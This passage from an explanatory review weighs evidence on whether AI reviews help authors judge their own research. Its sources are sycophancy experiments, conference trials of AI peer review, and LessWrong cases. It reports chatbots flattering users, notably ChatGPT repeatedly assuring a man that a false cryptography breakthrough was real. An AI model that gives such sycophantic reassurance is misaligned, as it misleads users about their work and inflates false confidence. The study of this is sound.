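However, these effects came from chatbots that the researchers had told to be sycophantic. According to a later paper by the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on political attitudes. The experiments are therefore better evidence about extremely sycophantic chatbots than about ordinary ones with no special instructions.

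*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, covers more personal beliefs. In the experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with either a sycophantic or a more critical chatbot. The first group was about 25% more convinced afterward that they had been in the right and about 10% less willing to make amends. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial products do, so this result is closer to everyday use.

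In related experiments, people read a single reply about an imagined quarrel. Neither using a warm, human-like style instead of a neutral one nor telling people that an AI had written the reply significantly changed how right they felt. The reply had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, which is a concern for anyone who turns to a chatbot because it has no stake in the project.

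Conlon and Schwardmann point out that every participant got some AI advice, so the results can't show how convinced either group would have been with none. The sycophantic chatbot may have raised people's conviction, or the critical one may have lowered it. The comparison can help someone decide which prompt to use, but it leaves open how asking a chatbot at all would affect their conviction.

### When sycophantic advice moderates people

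Conlon and Schwardmann included the missing group and got a more reassuring result. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, what to forecast for the stock market and how much to share with a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning, then made their decision either after chatting with an AI or without one.

The AI was sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and it was more agreeable than disagreeable in all 30 tasks. Its advice still brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, a small but clear effect. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the advice would drive these people further apart. Even by a lenient test, the two sides moved closer in ten of the 30 tasks and further apart in one.

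A more sycophantic version of the AI brought people together less than the standard version did, but it didn't drive them further apart than deciding alone. People also found it less useful and less enjoyable. To check that the standard version was typical, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the participants' opening messages to 102 other models. The standard version was about as sycophantic as the average model, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

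The likely explanation is that the advice contained useful information and people allowed for its slant. Decisions moved closer together when the AI stated more facts and more opposing arguments. Frequent AI users, who presumably know how agreeable chatbots are, moved further from their first leanings than infrequent users did. In the number puzzle, the chatbot gave only examples, so people who got biased examples got no other help.

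On this evidence, a friendly review could still help the newcomer if it mentions the danger of deception along with the praise. The result is less encouraging when the model doesn't recognise a flaw, because the review then contains no useful information about it.

Authors may be less open-minded than the participants, who had formed their leanings minutes earlier about problems that somebody else had set. An author may have spent months on an idea and told friends about it. People who chatted with the AI also became more confident that they had made the best decision. On the questions with correct answers, their accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations, which justifies some of the extra confidence. On the other questions, as with a safety proposal, there was no way to check whether the extra confidence was justified.

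### Feedback on people's own writing

Naveed and Fain's user studies include the task most like seeking an AI review. They asked 198 people to write two complaint emails, one about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, then get feedback from GPT-5.4-mini at least twice and revise. People got the default model, a version instructed to be accurate, or one of two versions instructed to be sycophantic.

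An AI grader that wasn't told which version had given the feedback rated the final emails about equally good in every group. Average gains ranged from 0.24 to 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 5. People with the accuracy-focused reviewer added about 15 words to each email, compared with 7 to 9 for the others, but the extra work didn't detectably affect quality.

Naveed and Fain's study shows how an author can put in more work after a tougher review without producing anything better. Sycophancy could still harm proposals, though. An email to a landlord has no fatal flaw to find, and even a flattering reviewer can suggest a clearer sentence. The study also didn't measure how confident people were in their emails.

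They did measure confidence in a separate study, in which 200 people discussed policy questions such as a four-day working week. Confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and this rise did not differ significantly between the four versions. But confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-focused version and in only 3.6% with the default. That contrast is suggestive, although the overall difference between the four versions narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests.

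People liked the accuracy-focused version least. They gave it 3.7 out of 5 for trust, compared with 4.3 for the default model, and rated it less respectful and less satisfying. The two sycophantic versions did no better than the default, which was already agreeable. An author who chooses a reviewer by how trustworthy it feels may therefore choose the wrong one. Naveed and Fain can't say whether people objected to the disagreement itself or to how the model expressed it, and a more tactful version might have lost less trust.

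### How shallow objections could strengthen a belief

Even a review without flattery can make an author overconfident, because answering a long list of shallow objections can feel like passing a hard test. Psychologists studied similar reactions long before chatbots existed.

In the early 1960s, William McGuire studied beliefs that people had rarely heard challenged, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. He and Demetrios Papageorgis gave some students arguments for such a belief and gave others a few arguments against it, along with rebuttals. In a later session, the students read a strong attack on the belief.

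Without an attack, agreement averaged about 12.6 on a 15-point scale. After the attack, it fell to 6.6 among students with no preparation, 7.4 among those who had seen supporting arguments, and 10.3 among those who had seen rebuttals. McGuire compared the rebuttals to a vaccine, which prepares the body for a disease by exposing it to a weakened form. The rebuttals also protected students against attacks that used different arguments from those rebutted.

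Inoculation makes a belief harder to shake later, but doesn't necessarily make a person more confident now. That resistance could harm an author more than extra confidence would. After explaining why more raters and clearer definitions would deal with the shallow objections, the newcomer may have an answer ready when an expert eventually mentions deception. Still, McGuire deliberately chose beliefs that nearly everyone took for granted. People may hold their own new ideas quite differently, especially if they already suspect problems with them.

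Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman found a more immediate effect in *When good evidence goes bad* (2011): weak evidence for a prediction can make people think it less likely than if they had no evidence at all. For example, reading about a small tax credit for hybrid and electric cars lowered people's estimates of how common such cars would become. Fernbach and colleagues attribute this to people focusing on the weak cause they are given and neglecting other possible causes.

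A weak argument against a plan might similarly backfire and raise confidence in it. The newcomer might read that the raters should come from more countries, think about how easy that would be to arrange, and stop looking for other ways the plan could fail. This is an extrapolation, since Fernbach and colleagues tested weak support. Craig McKenzie, Susanna Lee and Karen Chen came closer to testing it in 2002, when they found that people who had heard one side of a dispute could become more confident in it after hearing a weak case from the other side.

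Some of that extra confidence is reasonable, because a review that produces only shallow objections has found no serious flaw, which is some evidence that the plan is sound. But it is a mistake to become much more confident than that, or to gain confidence with each objection answered, because ten good answers to shallow objections justify no more confidence in the main claim than one does.

For AI reviews, this is still a prediction from older psychology. The sycophancy experiments varied how agreeable a chatbot was, but none varied whether its objections were shallow or serious. A direct test would give everyone the same flawed proposal to defend, with either no review, a review containing ten shallow objections, or a review that names the flaw. Researchers would ask how confident each person was before and after. If they explained the flaw to everyone a week later, they could also see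 whether answering the shallow objections had made people harder to persuade.

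## Field trials and surveys of authors who received AI reviews

Tens of thousands of researchers have received AI reviews of their own papers. Several teams have recorded whether these researchers revised their papers or liked the reviews. None has measured whether the researchers had a more accurate idea of how sound their work was afterward, which is what the newcomer needs. The reviewed papers come from science and computing in general, so the results apply to safety proposals only by analogy.

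### Reviews that authors did not ask for

Only one of these field studies, *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), had a control group of authors who got no review. The researchers randomly chose about half of a set of papers posted in early 2024 on the preprint site arXiv. They emailed the authors a private link to AI feedback, which combined a review with alternative titles and a grammar check. The other authors received no email. After the researchers excluded papers that had already been updated before the emails went out, 31,020 remained.

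Over the next month, authors who got feedback posted 12.55% more revised versions per paper than those who didn't. The absolute increase was 0.005 per paper, or one extra revision for every 200 papers, which implies about 0.040 revisions per paper without feedback and 0.045 with it.

The effect is small partly because the emails were unsolicited and arrived one to five months after the authors posted their papers. Many authors probably never opened the link, and the average includes them. Someone who asks for a review will presumably pay more attention to it.

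The feedback itself may not have caused the extra revisions. The control group got no email, and any message about a paper might have prompted some authors to upload a new version they already had. Wang and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because authors who got feedback seemed to make more substantive changes than the control group, while their surface edits hardly differed. But that analysis was exploratory and showed only a tendency.

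The increase in revisions came mainly from less established authors. Revisions rose by 18.9% among early-career authors and by 20.2% among authors with a lower h-index, a measure of how much other researchers cite someone's work. They rose by 19.9% for papers with no contacted author in a country where English is an official language. The estimates for the opposite groups were small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This fits the idea that people with few colleagues to ask, such as newcomers, respond most to an AI's comments.

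Wang and colleagues didn't measure whether any paper became more correct. In their data, a revision that removes a fatal flaw counts the same as one that adds an irrelevant baseline. They also didn't ask about confidence, so they can't distinguish an author who changed nothing because a favorable review reassured them from one who never read the review. The feedback came from 2024 models and was probably much worse than an author would get today.

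### A review for every paper at a conference

At its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPT-5 examined each paper in five stages, from its narrative to its significance, then criticised and revised its draft review. The reviews cost less than a dollar each and contained no score or recommendation.

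Authors and committee members could then rate the reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. The table compares the average ratings.

| Quality of the review | AI reviews compared with human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | 0.67 better |
| Raising points the reader hadn't considered | 0.61 better |
| Suggesting improvements to the research design | 0.49 better |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | 0.38 worse |
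| Avoiding technical errors of its own | 0.22 worse |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |

Only 575 of the survey's 5,834 responses came from authors rating an AI review, about one for every 40 papers. Authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, possibly because human reviews included ratings that could get a paper rejected, while the AI reviews had no ratings.

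Committee members can better judge what a review left out, since they read it alongside reviews by other people. Of those who rated AI reviews, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found concerns that a human would have had difficulty catching. But 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, while 14.0% disagreed. The AI review changed how 13.8% evaluated or interpreted the paper, by their own account. This suggests that few of the AI's many objections were decisive, though a good review may also leave an opinion unchanged because the opinion was already correct.

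The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI judged novelty, significance and impact badly. Biswas and colleagues' own test with planted errors also found a weakness in judging significance. Their system found 76% of the errors in correctness but only 45% of those in significance. The stage devoted to significance had found 53%, so the model dropped some valid objections when it compiled its final review. An author who asks a chatbot to condense a long review could lose an important objection in the same way.

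### Google's Paper Assistant Tool

Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which did well at finding errors in published proofs, has also reviewed papers before submission. Google offered it to authors submitting to the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading theoretical computer science conference, in November 2025 and to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in January 2026. Only the authors saw the feedback. Jayaram and colleagues report that the tool reviewed over 4,700 papers for the two conferences, using an older model than in the test on published proofs.

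| Authors' answers | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use the tool again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Found the feedback very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Said it made the paper clearer | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| Found the feedback mostly or entirely factual | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Said it found serious gaps in the theory that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |

The last row is the most impressive, but the ICML figure of 35.4% covers only authors whose papers contained theory, according to Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*. Among authors with experimental results, 31% said the feedback had led them to run new experiments.

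One author, Vijay Vazirani of the University of California, Irvine, said the tool had found a subtle but fatal bug in an algorithm in time to fix it. Another had overlooked a simple bug for months and had to change and add seven or eight pages after the tool found it. These reports are better evidence than the satisfaction ratings, because authors have reason to resist being told their work has a serious bug and can check the proof themselves. The reports show that the tool catches some fatal flaws, but not what share it catches.

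### Conflicting satisfaction figures

Official pages give different figures for how many STOC authors found the tool helpful. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2025), in *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists*, reported that 97% did and that 81% found their papers clearer. They counted only respondents who had agreed to let Google publish their feedback.

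A month later, *ICML Experimental Program using Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, gave 94% and 85% instead. *NeurIPS Supports Authors with Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)*, by Deisenroth, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, and *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, by Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, repeated the 94% when those two machine-learning conferences adopted the tool. The 85% for clarity matches the 85.1% in the table, which covers all 124 respondents, so the 94% probably describes everyone who answered, and the 97% only those who consented to publication. The table's 92.7% is slightly lower than the 94%, perhaps because it leaves out people who found the tool only somewhat helpful.

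The ICML figures differ by much more. The retrospective reports that 73.3% of 869 respondents found the feedback very or mostly helpful, compared with 90.7% of 733 in the later paper. The 136 extra responses can't explain the gap, because even if all of them had been negative, the share would have fallen only to about 77%. The two documents agree almost exactly on the other questions, so they probably count different answers as "helpful".

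### Who answers the survey

Self-selection can distort these surveys both when authors decide whether to use the tool and when they decide whether to answer questions about it. The first was a small problem at STOC, where authors had opted in more than 80% of submitted papers by the end of the experiment. At ICML, authors used the tool on about 4,500 of 24,371 submissions, and Google got 869 responses. The ICML results therefore describe at most 4% of submissions.

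Suppose 1,000 authors use a tool and it finds a serious gap for 150 of them. Half of those 150 answer the survey because they are grateful and have something to report, but only 16% of the other 850 answer. That makes 75 responses reporting a serious gap and 136 reporting none, so the share is 36% among respondents but 15% among all authors. These numbers are made up, but the overall response rate of 21% is close to ICML's.

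In the extreme case where none of the ICML authors who didn't respond had a serious gap, and theory authors were as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share with a serious gap would be about 7%. That would still make a free review worthwhile. The bias could also run the other way, since annoyed people also tend to answer surveys. Biswas and colleagues found more kinds of complaint than of praise in the written comments at AAAI, and suggest that dissatisfied people are more likely to comment.

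### Why a satisfied author may have a poor review

Even if every author had answered, the ratings wouldn't measure how accurate the reviews were. At STOC, 92.7% of respondents found the feedback very or mostly helpful, but only 55.8% found it mostly or entirely factual, so at least a third found it helpful without thinking it mostly factual. That is reasonable if one good objection makes up for several bad ones.

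The usefulness of an AI review depends on whether the author can tell useful comments from hallucinations. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff say that the STOC authors could readily do this because they were experts in their fields. A newcomer might spend a week on a hallucination, or dismiss the one good objection along with the bad ones.

Missed flaws are a bigger problem, because authors can't mark a review down for a flaw that neither they nor the AI noticed. If the tool missed a fatal flaw but corrected typos and improved the abstract, the author would truthfully report that the feedback was helpful and the paper clearer. NeurIPS and ICLR both warn in their announcements that the tool can miss flaws, but a survey of satisfied users can't measure how often it does.

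STOC also told authors that the tool mainly checked whether a paper's mathematics was rigorous on its own terms, and that it lacked specialist knowledge of the area. Such rigor isn't most of what matters in a safety proposal, though it may be for a theorem.

### Sorting useful critiques from the rest

GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches how much good charities do per dollar, asked chatbots to attack its own research in six areas. It judged the critiques by whether they might change its conclusions, a stricter standard than helpfulness. About 85% failed, either because they misunderstood the research (false alarms) or because they were unlikely to affect the result (shallow objections).

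GiveWell's prompt asked for 15 critiques per area, of which roughly two were worth pursuing. Researchers spent about 75 minutes sifting the output for each area, or a little over half an hour per useful critique. GiveWell later guessed that newer models had raised the useful share to about 30%, which would halve the time per useful critique. It still didn't think this was enough to change how its researchers worked.

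The useful critiques mostly drew on studies that GiveWell hadn't yet read. For example, one critique was that people treated for syphilis might catch it again because few of their partners get treatment, and it came with pointers to relevant research. The AI added little on bed nets, which GiveWell had already studied thoroughly. Someone who has read little of the literature may therefore get more useful objections than a specialist would, but will also find it harder to pick them out, and GiveWell found that AI didn't help with that.

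GiveWell's judges were assessing criticism of their own organisation's work, so they may have dismissed some critiques too quickly. GiveWell also hasn't rigorously compared the method with having researchers spend the same 75 minutes reading the literature.

### Matching what human reviewers said

*Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026) reports a much higher success rate, but by a different standard. Wu had ten AI reviewers with different profiles comment on each of 20 computer-architecture submissions from Wu's own history. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the comments and also judged which ones matched those of the original human reviewers. The AI comments covered an average of 85% of the human reviewers' points on each paper, and 139 of the 145 major points overall.

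That seems to conflict with AAAI, where half of the committee members said the AI had missed points a human would have caught. One likely reason is that Wu's AI reviewers made about 94 comments per paper, so some were almost certain to match, especially since a comment counted as a match even if it only approached the same point from a related angle. About 29 comments per paper matched nothing the human reviewers had written, although Wu points out that some of these may be real problems that nobody recorded.

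The human reviews are also an imperfect standard, because the score doesn't drop when both the human reviewers and the AI miss a flaw. Nobody revised a paper in response to the AI comments, so the study can't directly answer the question in its title.

The AI reviewers' recommendations would have been a poor guide for the author. Their combined recommendation leaned towards rejection for 19 of the 20 papers, including all but one of those that conferences accepted. It was less negative for accepted papers than for rejected ones, so it contained some information about relative quality, but an author with a single paper would have seen only a recommendation to reject it.

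Wu's software did make the long list easier to use. It grouped similar comments and ranked the groups by severity and by how many AI reviewers had raised them. The top six groups contained half of the human concerns that the AI had caught. Like majority voting, though, this ranking can make an objection easy to miss if only one reviewer raised it.

### Higher scores after revision

In *An AI-Driven Open-Access Platform for Human and AI Scientists*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) report on their site AiraXiv, which handled 114 submissions to a 2025 conference on AI scientists, 82 of them AI-generated. Three AI reviewers scored each paper, and authors could upload a new version at any time. Authors updated about 19% of the submissions, and the new versions generally had higher AI scores than the originals. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that the feedback helped authors improve their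 work.

The revisions may have improved the papers, but the scores would probably have risen even if they hadn't. Authors who revised until the AI reviewers approved could have learned what those reviewers favored without fixing the flaws in their papers. Chance could also have contributed. An author whose paper gets an unluckily low score has more reason to revise, and the next score will probably be higher even if the changes make no difference.

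*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 230 publications and records. It cites controlled studies in which changes to a paper shifted AI reviewers' judgements without improving the underlying evidence. Wang, Li and colleagues add that a higher score in such cases could reflect clearer writing rather than manipulation.

The AI scores on AiraXiv correlated at 0.43 with human experts' decisions to accept or reject, so they have some connection to quality. But the correlation is too weak to show that a paper's second version is sounder because it scored higher than the first. A better test would be to give experts both versions of each paper, without saying which came first, and ask whether the main flaws had gone.

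### Confidence in a readable abstract

Only one of these experiments compared authors' confidence with an outcome, and it used AI drafts instead of AI reviews. Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 people with a background in computer science to edit abstracts for an imaginary conference in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*. Some got the original abstract of a published paper, and others got one that GPT-4o had written from the paper's contents. Participants estimated how likely reviewers were to accept each abstract, and could win money if reviewers accepted it.

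People who weren't told where the abstracts came from were slightly but significantly more confident in their edited versions of the AI-written ones. But reviewers accepted 70.6% of the edited AI abstracts and 73.0% of the edited human ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Readability seems to explain much of the extra confidence. People found the AI abstracts easier to read, and once Hazra and colleagues accounted for this, the effect of AI authorship fell by nearly half and was no longer statistically significant. A chatbot that polishes the newcomer's proposal could raise their confidence in the same way. This could be a common side effect of AI reviews, since most users of Google's tool said it had made their papers clearer.

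However, the participants were editing summaries of other people's published work and predicting whether reviewers would like the summaries. They may judge their own ideas differently. The experiment also can't show how confidence changes when a review identifies a serious flaw.

### The missing trial

Conferences have run or planned randomised trials of AI feedback, but mostly for reviewers. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) describes a trial at ICLR 2025 that covered more than 20,000 reviews. The AI feedback made reviews clearer and more informative. NeurIPS has designed an experiment in which reviewers work with a language model under different levels of guidance, and area chairs assess the resulting reviews.

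A smaller planned study comes closer to what the newcomer needs. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a plan for 50 students to each review a paper and lock in their opinions. One of two groups will then get AI feedback, while the other continues alone for the same amount of time. The researchers will check whether the feedback helps students find major problems without leading them to raise false ones or making their judgements worse. But the students will be reviewing other people's work.

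Nobody has yet run the same kind of trial with authors. In such a trial, each author would first estimate the chance that their main claim has a fatal flaw. Researchers would then randomly assign them an AI review, a human review, or extra time to work alone, and ask for a new estimate. Experts who had seen neither the reviews nor the estimates would then judge whether the work was sound.

The Brier score is a standard way to score such estimates. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a flaw and 0 for none, so lower is better. Suppose 100 newcomers get clean reviews and 78 of their proposals are fatally flawed, the same share as in the first example with Bayes' rule. If the reviews lead every newcomer to lower their estimate from 0.2 to 0.1, the average score worsens from 0.51 to 0.63. If they had all answered 0.78, the average would have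 been 0.17. These newcomers might well say in a survey that the review was helpful.

The trial would need both sound and flawed work. Since most newcomers' proposals fail, a reviewer that condemned everything would improve their average score just by making them all less confident. The trial should mainly test whether confidence falls more among authors whose work is flawed than among those whose work is sound.

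Google's conference programmes could have covered much of this by giving the tool to a random half the authors who wanted it and adding two questions about confidence. Deciding which papers are sound is harder, and experts often disagree about that for safety proposals. A contest like the Alignment Research Center's would make it easier because the organisers could check each proposal against the known counterexamples. They could also ask entrants how confident they were in their proposals before and after an AI review.

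## Case reports from newcomers and AI laboratories

Until someone runs that trial, individual cases are the most direct evidence of what happens when people working on AI safety rely on AI reviews, though nobody selected these cases to be representative. Forum moderators see what newcomers submit after months of work with a chatbot, and Anthropic publishes its models' reviews of its own safety assessments.

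### People persuaded of a false discovery

LessWrong is a forum where many people post AI safety ideas. In *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* (2025), the contributor eggsyntax advises people who think they have made a discovery with a chatbot's help. Typically, these people have had a long conversation with the chatbot, have never published in the field, and have relied on the chatbot for some of the work, such as putting the idea into mathematical terms. The chatbot may also have told them that their doubts show the idea is valid. If they accept this, their doubts will no longer lead them to reject the idea.

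*The New York Times* documented one such case in August 2025. Over three weeks that May, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter living near Toronto, spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT. He came to believe that he and ChatGPT had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet, and he contacted security agencies to warn them. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it kept reassuring him. He finally described the theory to Google's Gemini, which estimated a near-zero chance that it was real.

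The reporters, Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman, then had Gemini and Claude each take over the ChatGPT conversation at various points. Both went along with the theory much as ChatGPT had, although Gemini had rejected it when Brooks described it without the earlier conversation. The two Gemini tests may have used different versions of the model, but they suggest that newcomers should give a second chatbot the proposal without the chat that produced it.

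### A check for authors, and its critics

eggsyntax proposes three steps. The author first gives a written summary to a leading model that has no record of the earlier conversations. The suggested prompt doesn't say who wrote the summary, which should remove most of the bias that Naveed and Fain measured when users claimed authorship. It also mentions that some people have been fooled into thinking they are doing novel research, and asks how far this project is a case of that. This reminds the model how often such projects fail.

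Before reading the answer, the author should decide how much weight to give it. The author should not show a critical answer to the original chatbot, which will probably generate reasons to dismiss the criticism. The second step is to state a testable hypothesis, publicly record its predictions, and run an experiment that could prove it wrong. The author should post a short version and ask people for feedback only after completing these steps.

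Readers tried the first step on doubtful essays of their own. One had drafted an essay claiming that ageing extends lifespan. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised it lavishly, GPT-5 Thinking was more critical, and Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the reader's opinion. Another reader had a long AI-written text that GPT-5 Pro had spent hours revising. The reader called it slop but hadn't read the latest version. When asked to compare the text with several well-known essays, GPT-5 Pro judged it the best, perhaps because the model had helped write it.

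eggsyntax planned to stop recommending Gemini, and replied that models tend to give projects the benefit of the doubt even with this prompt. If so, a critical answer is much stronger evidence than a favourable one. The models in the readers' trials are more than a year old. Their successors do far better at rejecting false mathematical claims, but nobody has repeated the trials with them.

A commenter, Charlie Steiner, objected to the second step, pointing out that scientists also do useful work without a hypothesis or an experiment, for example by building equipment or explaining existing results. Steiner thought the strict version might seem to its intended readers like a rule invented to win the argument. eggsyntax agreed with most of this but kept the rule, because people who have been fooled would assume that any exception applied to them.

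Both have a point about safety proposals. Requiring an experiment for every proposal would rule out some good work on systems that don't exist yet. But the newcomer with the approval-rating plan could at least predict how many false reports raters will notice, and then test that prediction. If a newcomer can't name any result that would count against the plan, the plan may be too vague to test.

Other commenters thought the prompt should ask whether the project solves a problem that anybody in the field cares about. eggsyntax considered importance too subjective to include. Omitting it may be reasonable in a general guide, but it leaves a serious gap for safety proposals, which can be correct and still irrelevant.

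One commenter thought authors should engage with each criticism rather than decide in advance how much to trust the answer. eggsyntax replied that people who have been fooled have already had plenty of feedback on details, and that without a prior commitment they can easily dismiss whatever they don't want to hear. The right approach probably depends on whether the author can check an objection. If so, they should check it, and if not, they are better off with a rule set in advance.

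The guide, which warns about plausible AI text, briefly contained an example of the problem. A footnote included a letter written by GPT-5 that showed how Einstein might have introduced special relativity. A commenter who knew the physics objected that the letter had no equations and presented several already known principles as new. eggsyntax, who didn't know the field well enough to notice these faults, removed the letter.

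### Newcomers to alignment research

Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, estimated in *Raemon's Shortform* in 2025 that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about a strange, supposedly self-aware process they had discovered while talking to a chatbot. A colleague's table put the figure at about eight a day, up from less than one.

Eight months later, Raemon was seeing fewer of these posts and more that looked like real alignment research, meaning work on getting AI systems to do what people intend. A typical author had spent months running experiments with ChatGPT's help, such as disabling parts of a model to see how its behaviour changed. Many said they weren't experts but had tried in good faith to check their work. The posts sounded plausible at first, but usually didn't explain why the experiment should reveal anything interesting. The moderators disagreed about whether the work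 in a couple of them was legitimate.

When a reader asked what was wrong with such work, a moderator guessed that the authors had really built and run the code they described, but had then judged the altered model by asking it simple questions whose answers didn't mean much. The moderator thought they were earnest but lacked many layers of judgement, and that helping them would start with explaining that their first round of work was "basically fake" and how to start again.

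If that guess is right, the fatal flaw is in the step from the experiment to the claim. The approval-rating proposal has its flaw in the same step. A chatbot can truthfully tell these authors that their code runs and that their graphs match their data, so an author who asks only whether the experiment worked may never learn about the flaw.

The reader had wanted to know whether these people understood their own experiments but didn't know about earlier work, or whether they didn't understand what their code was doing. An AI review would probably help the first group more, because a model can easily point out that someone published the same result three years ago. It is harder to explain to beginners why their numbers have no bearing on the question, especially if they have spent months collecting them.

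Experienced users can also overrate AI text. In a discussion under Raemon's post, a commenter presented an AI-written version of their own argument as shorter and better. Other readers found that it had lost the interesting parts. After rereading it, the commenter agreed, and said that AI text is good enough at first glance to make people forget to criticise it as they would their own. The commenter saw the problem after a few replies, but a newcomer whose post the moderators reject may not get any.

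### A draft that stayed unpublished

A commenter on LessWrong's 2025 policy on AI writing described a better experience. They had asked a model what an alignment researcher who works on current kinds of AI might think of a draft post. They said the draft, still unpublished, was now much better, and they planned to ask for this kind of feedback much more often.

The commenter asked how a particular sort of critic would likely react, which may have helped because it gives a model less reason to praise the author than asking for its own opinion does. The commenter also proposed that LessWrong give new users a standard prompt of this kind so they could get criticism before submitting anything.

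This was probably a success for AI review, but the commenter didn't say why the draft stayed unpublished or whether anyone else had read it. The model may have exposed a fatal flaw, or the author may have run out of time or shelved a decent idea because of a mistaken objection.

### Why nobody can count these cases

Moderators see proposals only from newcomers who decide to post. Suppose 200 newcomers ask a chatbot to review flawed proposals, and 150 of them give up as a result. The moderators get 50 bad posts, the same number they would get if only 50 newcomers had asked for a review and none had given up.

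LessWrong also attracts an unusual share of these posts. After Raemon's first report, a reader spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to publish such material, and every one suggested LessWrong. The moderators may be receiving work from all over the internet, which would make eight posts a day less alarming than if they all came from the forum's regular readers.

The cases also can't show what people would have believed without AI. Cranks were writing to physicists long before chatbots. One commenter on eggsyntax's guide recalled once thinking, with no chatbot involved, that they had solved P versus NP, the question of whether every puzzle whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Their method turned hard puzzles into easy ones, but they found for themselves that turning the solutions back was as hard as the original problem.

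eggsyntax offered a "wild guess" that chatbots had increased the number of people with false breakthroughs perhaps tenfold. LessWrong's count rose by about that much, but a chatbot also makes it easier to write up an idea and suggests where to send it. Some of the new posts may come from people who would once have believed the same thing and kept it to themselves.

We can still learn a good deal about causes from a single transcript. Brooks repeatedly doubted the theory, and the chatbot reassured him each time. It is hard to see how he would have come to believe in a way of breaking encryption if the chatbot hadn't supplied the mathematics. This is decent evidence that a chatbot can create false confidence in a person, but it doesn't show how many people stop after the first reality check.

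### Forum rules on AI writing

LessWrong's current rules mostly concern who wrote the words. The policy it announced in early 2026 requires authors to put AI output in labelled blocks, including text that a model wrote and a person edited, and text that a model substantially revised. Authors don't have to label light AI edits, or facts and arguments that they found with AI help but wrote up in their own words. A newcomer can therefore ask for as many AI reviews as they like, but must label the proposal if a model rewrites it.

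The rule exists mainly because readers treat a post as evidence of what its author believes. If someone asks why the author is so confident about a claim, the author may realise that a model wrote the sentence and that they aren't very confident about it. Models can also change the meaning when editing a text, by swapping words or adding qualifications that the author doesn't notice.

One user suggested letting authors declare that they stood by a text as if they had written it. A moderator replied that people, including many established users, are surprisingly bad at judging whether this is true. This claim is based only on the moderators' experience, but it fits the experiment in which people were more confident in AI-written abstracts because the abstracts were easier to read.

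LessWrong now automatically rejects posts in which detection software finds too much unlabelled AI text, whether the author is new or established. Labelling doesn't help newcomers much, because the moderators say they are unlikely to approve a first post that is mostly labelled AI text.

The EA Forum (2026), which serves the effective altruism community, has chosen to label AI text rather than reject it. It first asked authors to disclose their AI use. Some disclosed when they didn't need to, while others posted low-effort AI text and claimed to have edited it substantially. Since July 2026 the forum has been trying out automatic labels based on scores from Pangram, an AI-text detector.

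Detectors don't measure whether a proposal is sound. A newcomer could write up the approval-rating plan by hand and pass, even though the plan has a fatal flaw. The rules save moderators time and push authors to put the argument in their own words, which might expose a gap. But they could also deny human feedback to the people who most need it. A newcomer who has a chatbot revise a draft until the chatbot approves may have the post rejected for its style and never learn what was wrong with the plan.

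### Claude's reviews of Anthropic's assessments

Professionals have started to publish AI reviews of their own safety documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released with the model in May, includes an assessment of whether the model has undesirable goals or misleads its users. Anthropic gave a near-final draft to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, and included its review in the published card.

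Unlike a chatbot that gets only a proposal, the reviewer could read many of Anthropic's internal Slack channels, including the vast majority of the staff's discussions of the assessment, and could direct other AI agents to help. It was told to compare the draft with those discussions and look for material misrepresentations and important omissions, not typos. It was also told to write a short opinion that Anthropic could publish, without competitively sensitive information or details that might help people misuse the model.

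Anthropic also told the reviewer not to read discussions of earlier reviews. Without that instruction, the reviewer had found its review of the previous model, Opus 4.7, and mostly repeated it. A reader of both reviews could have mistaken the second for new evidence.

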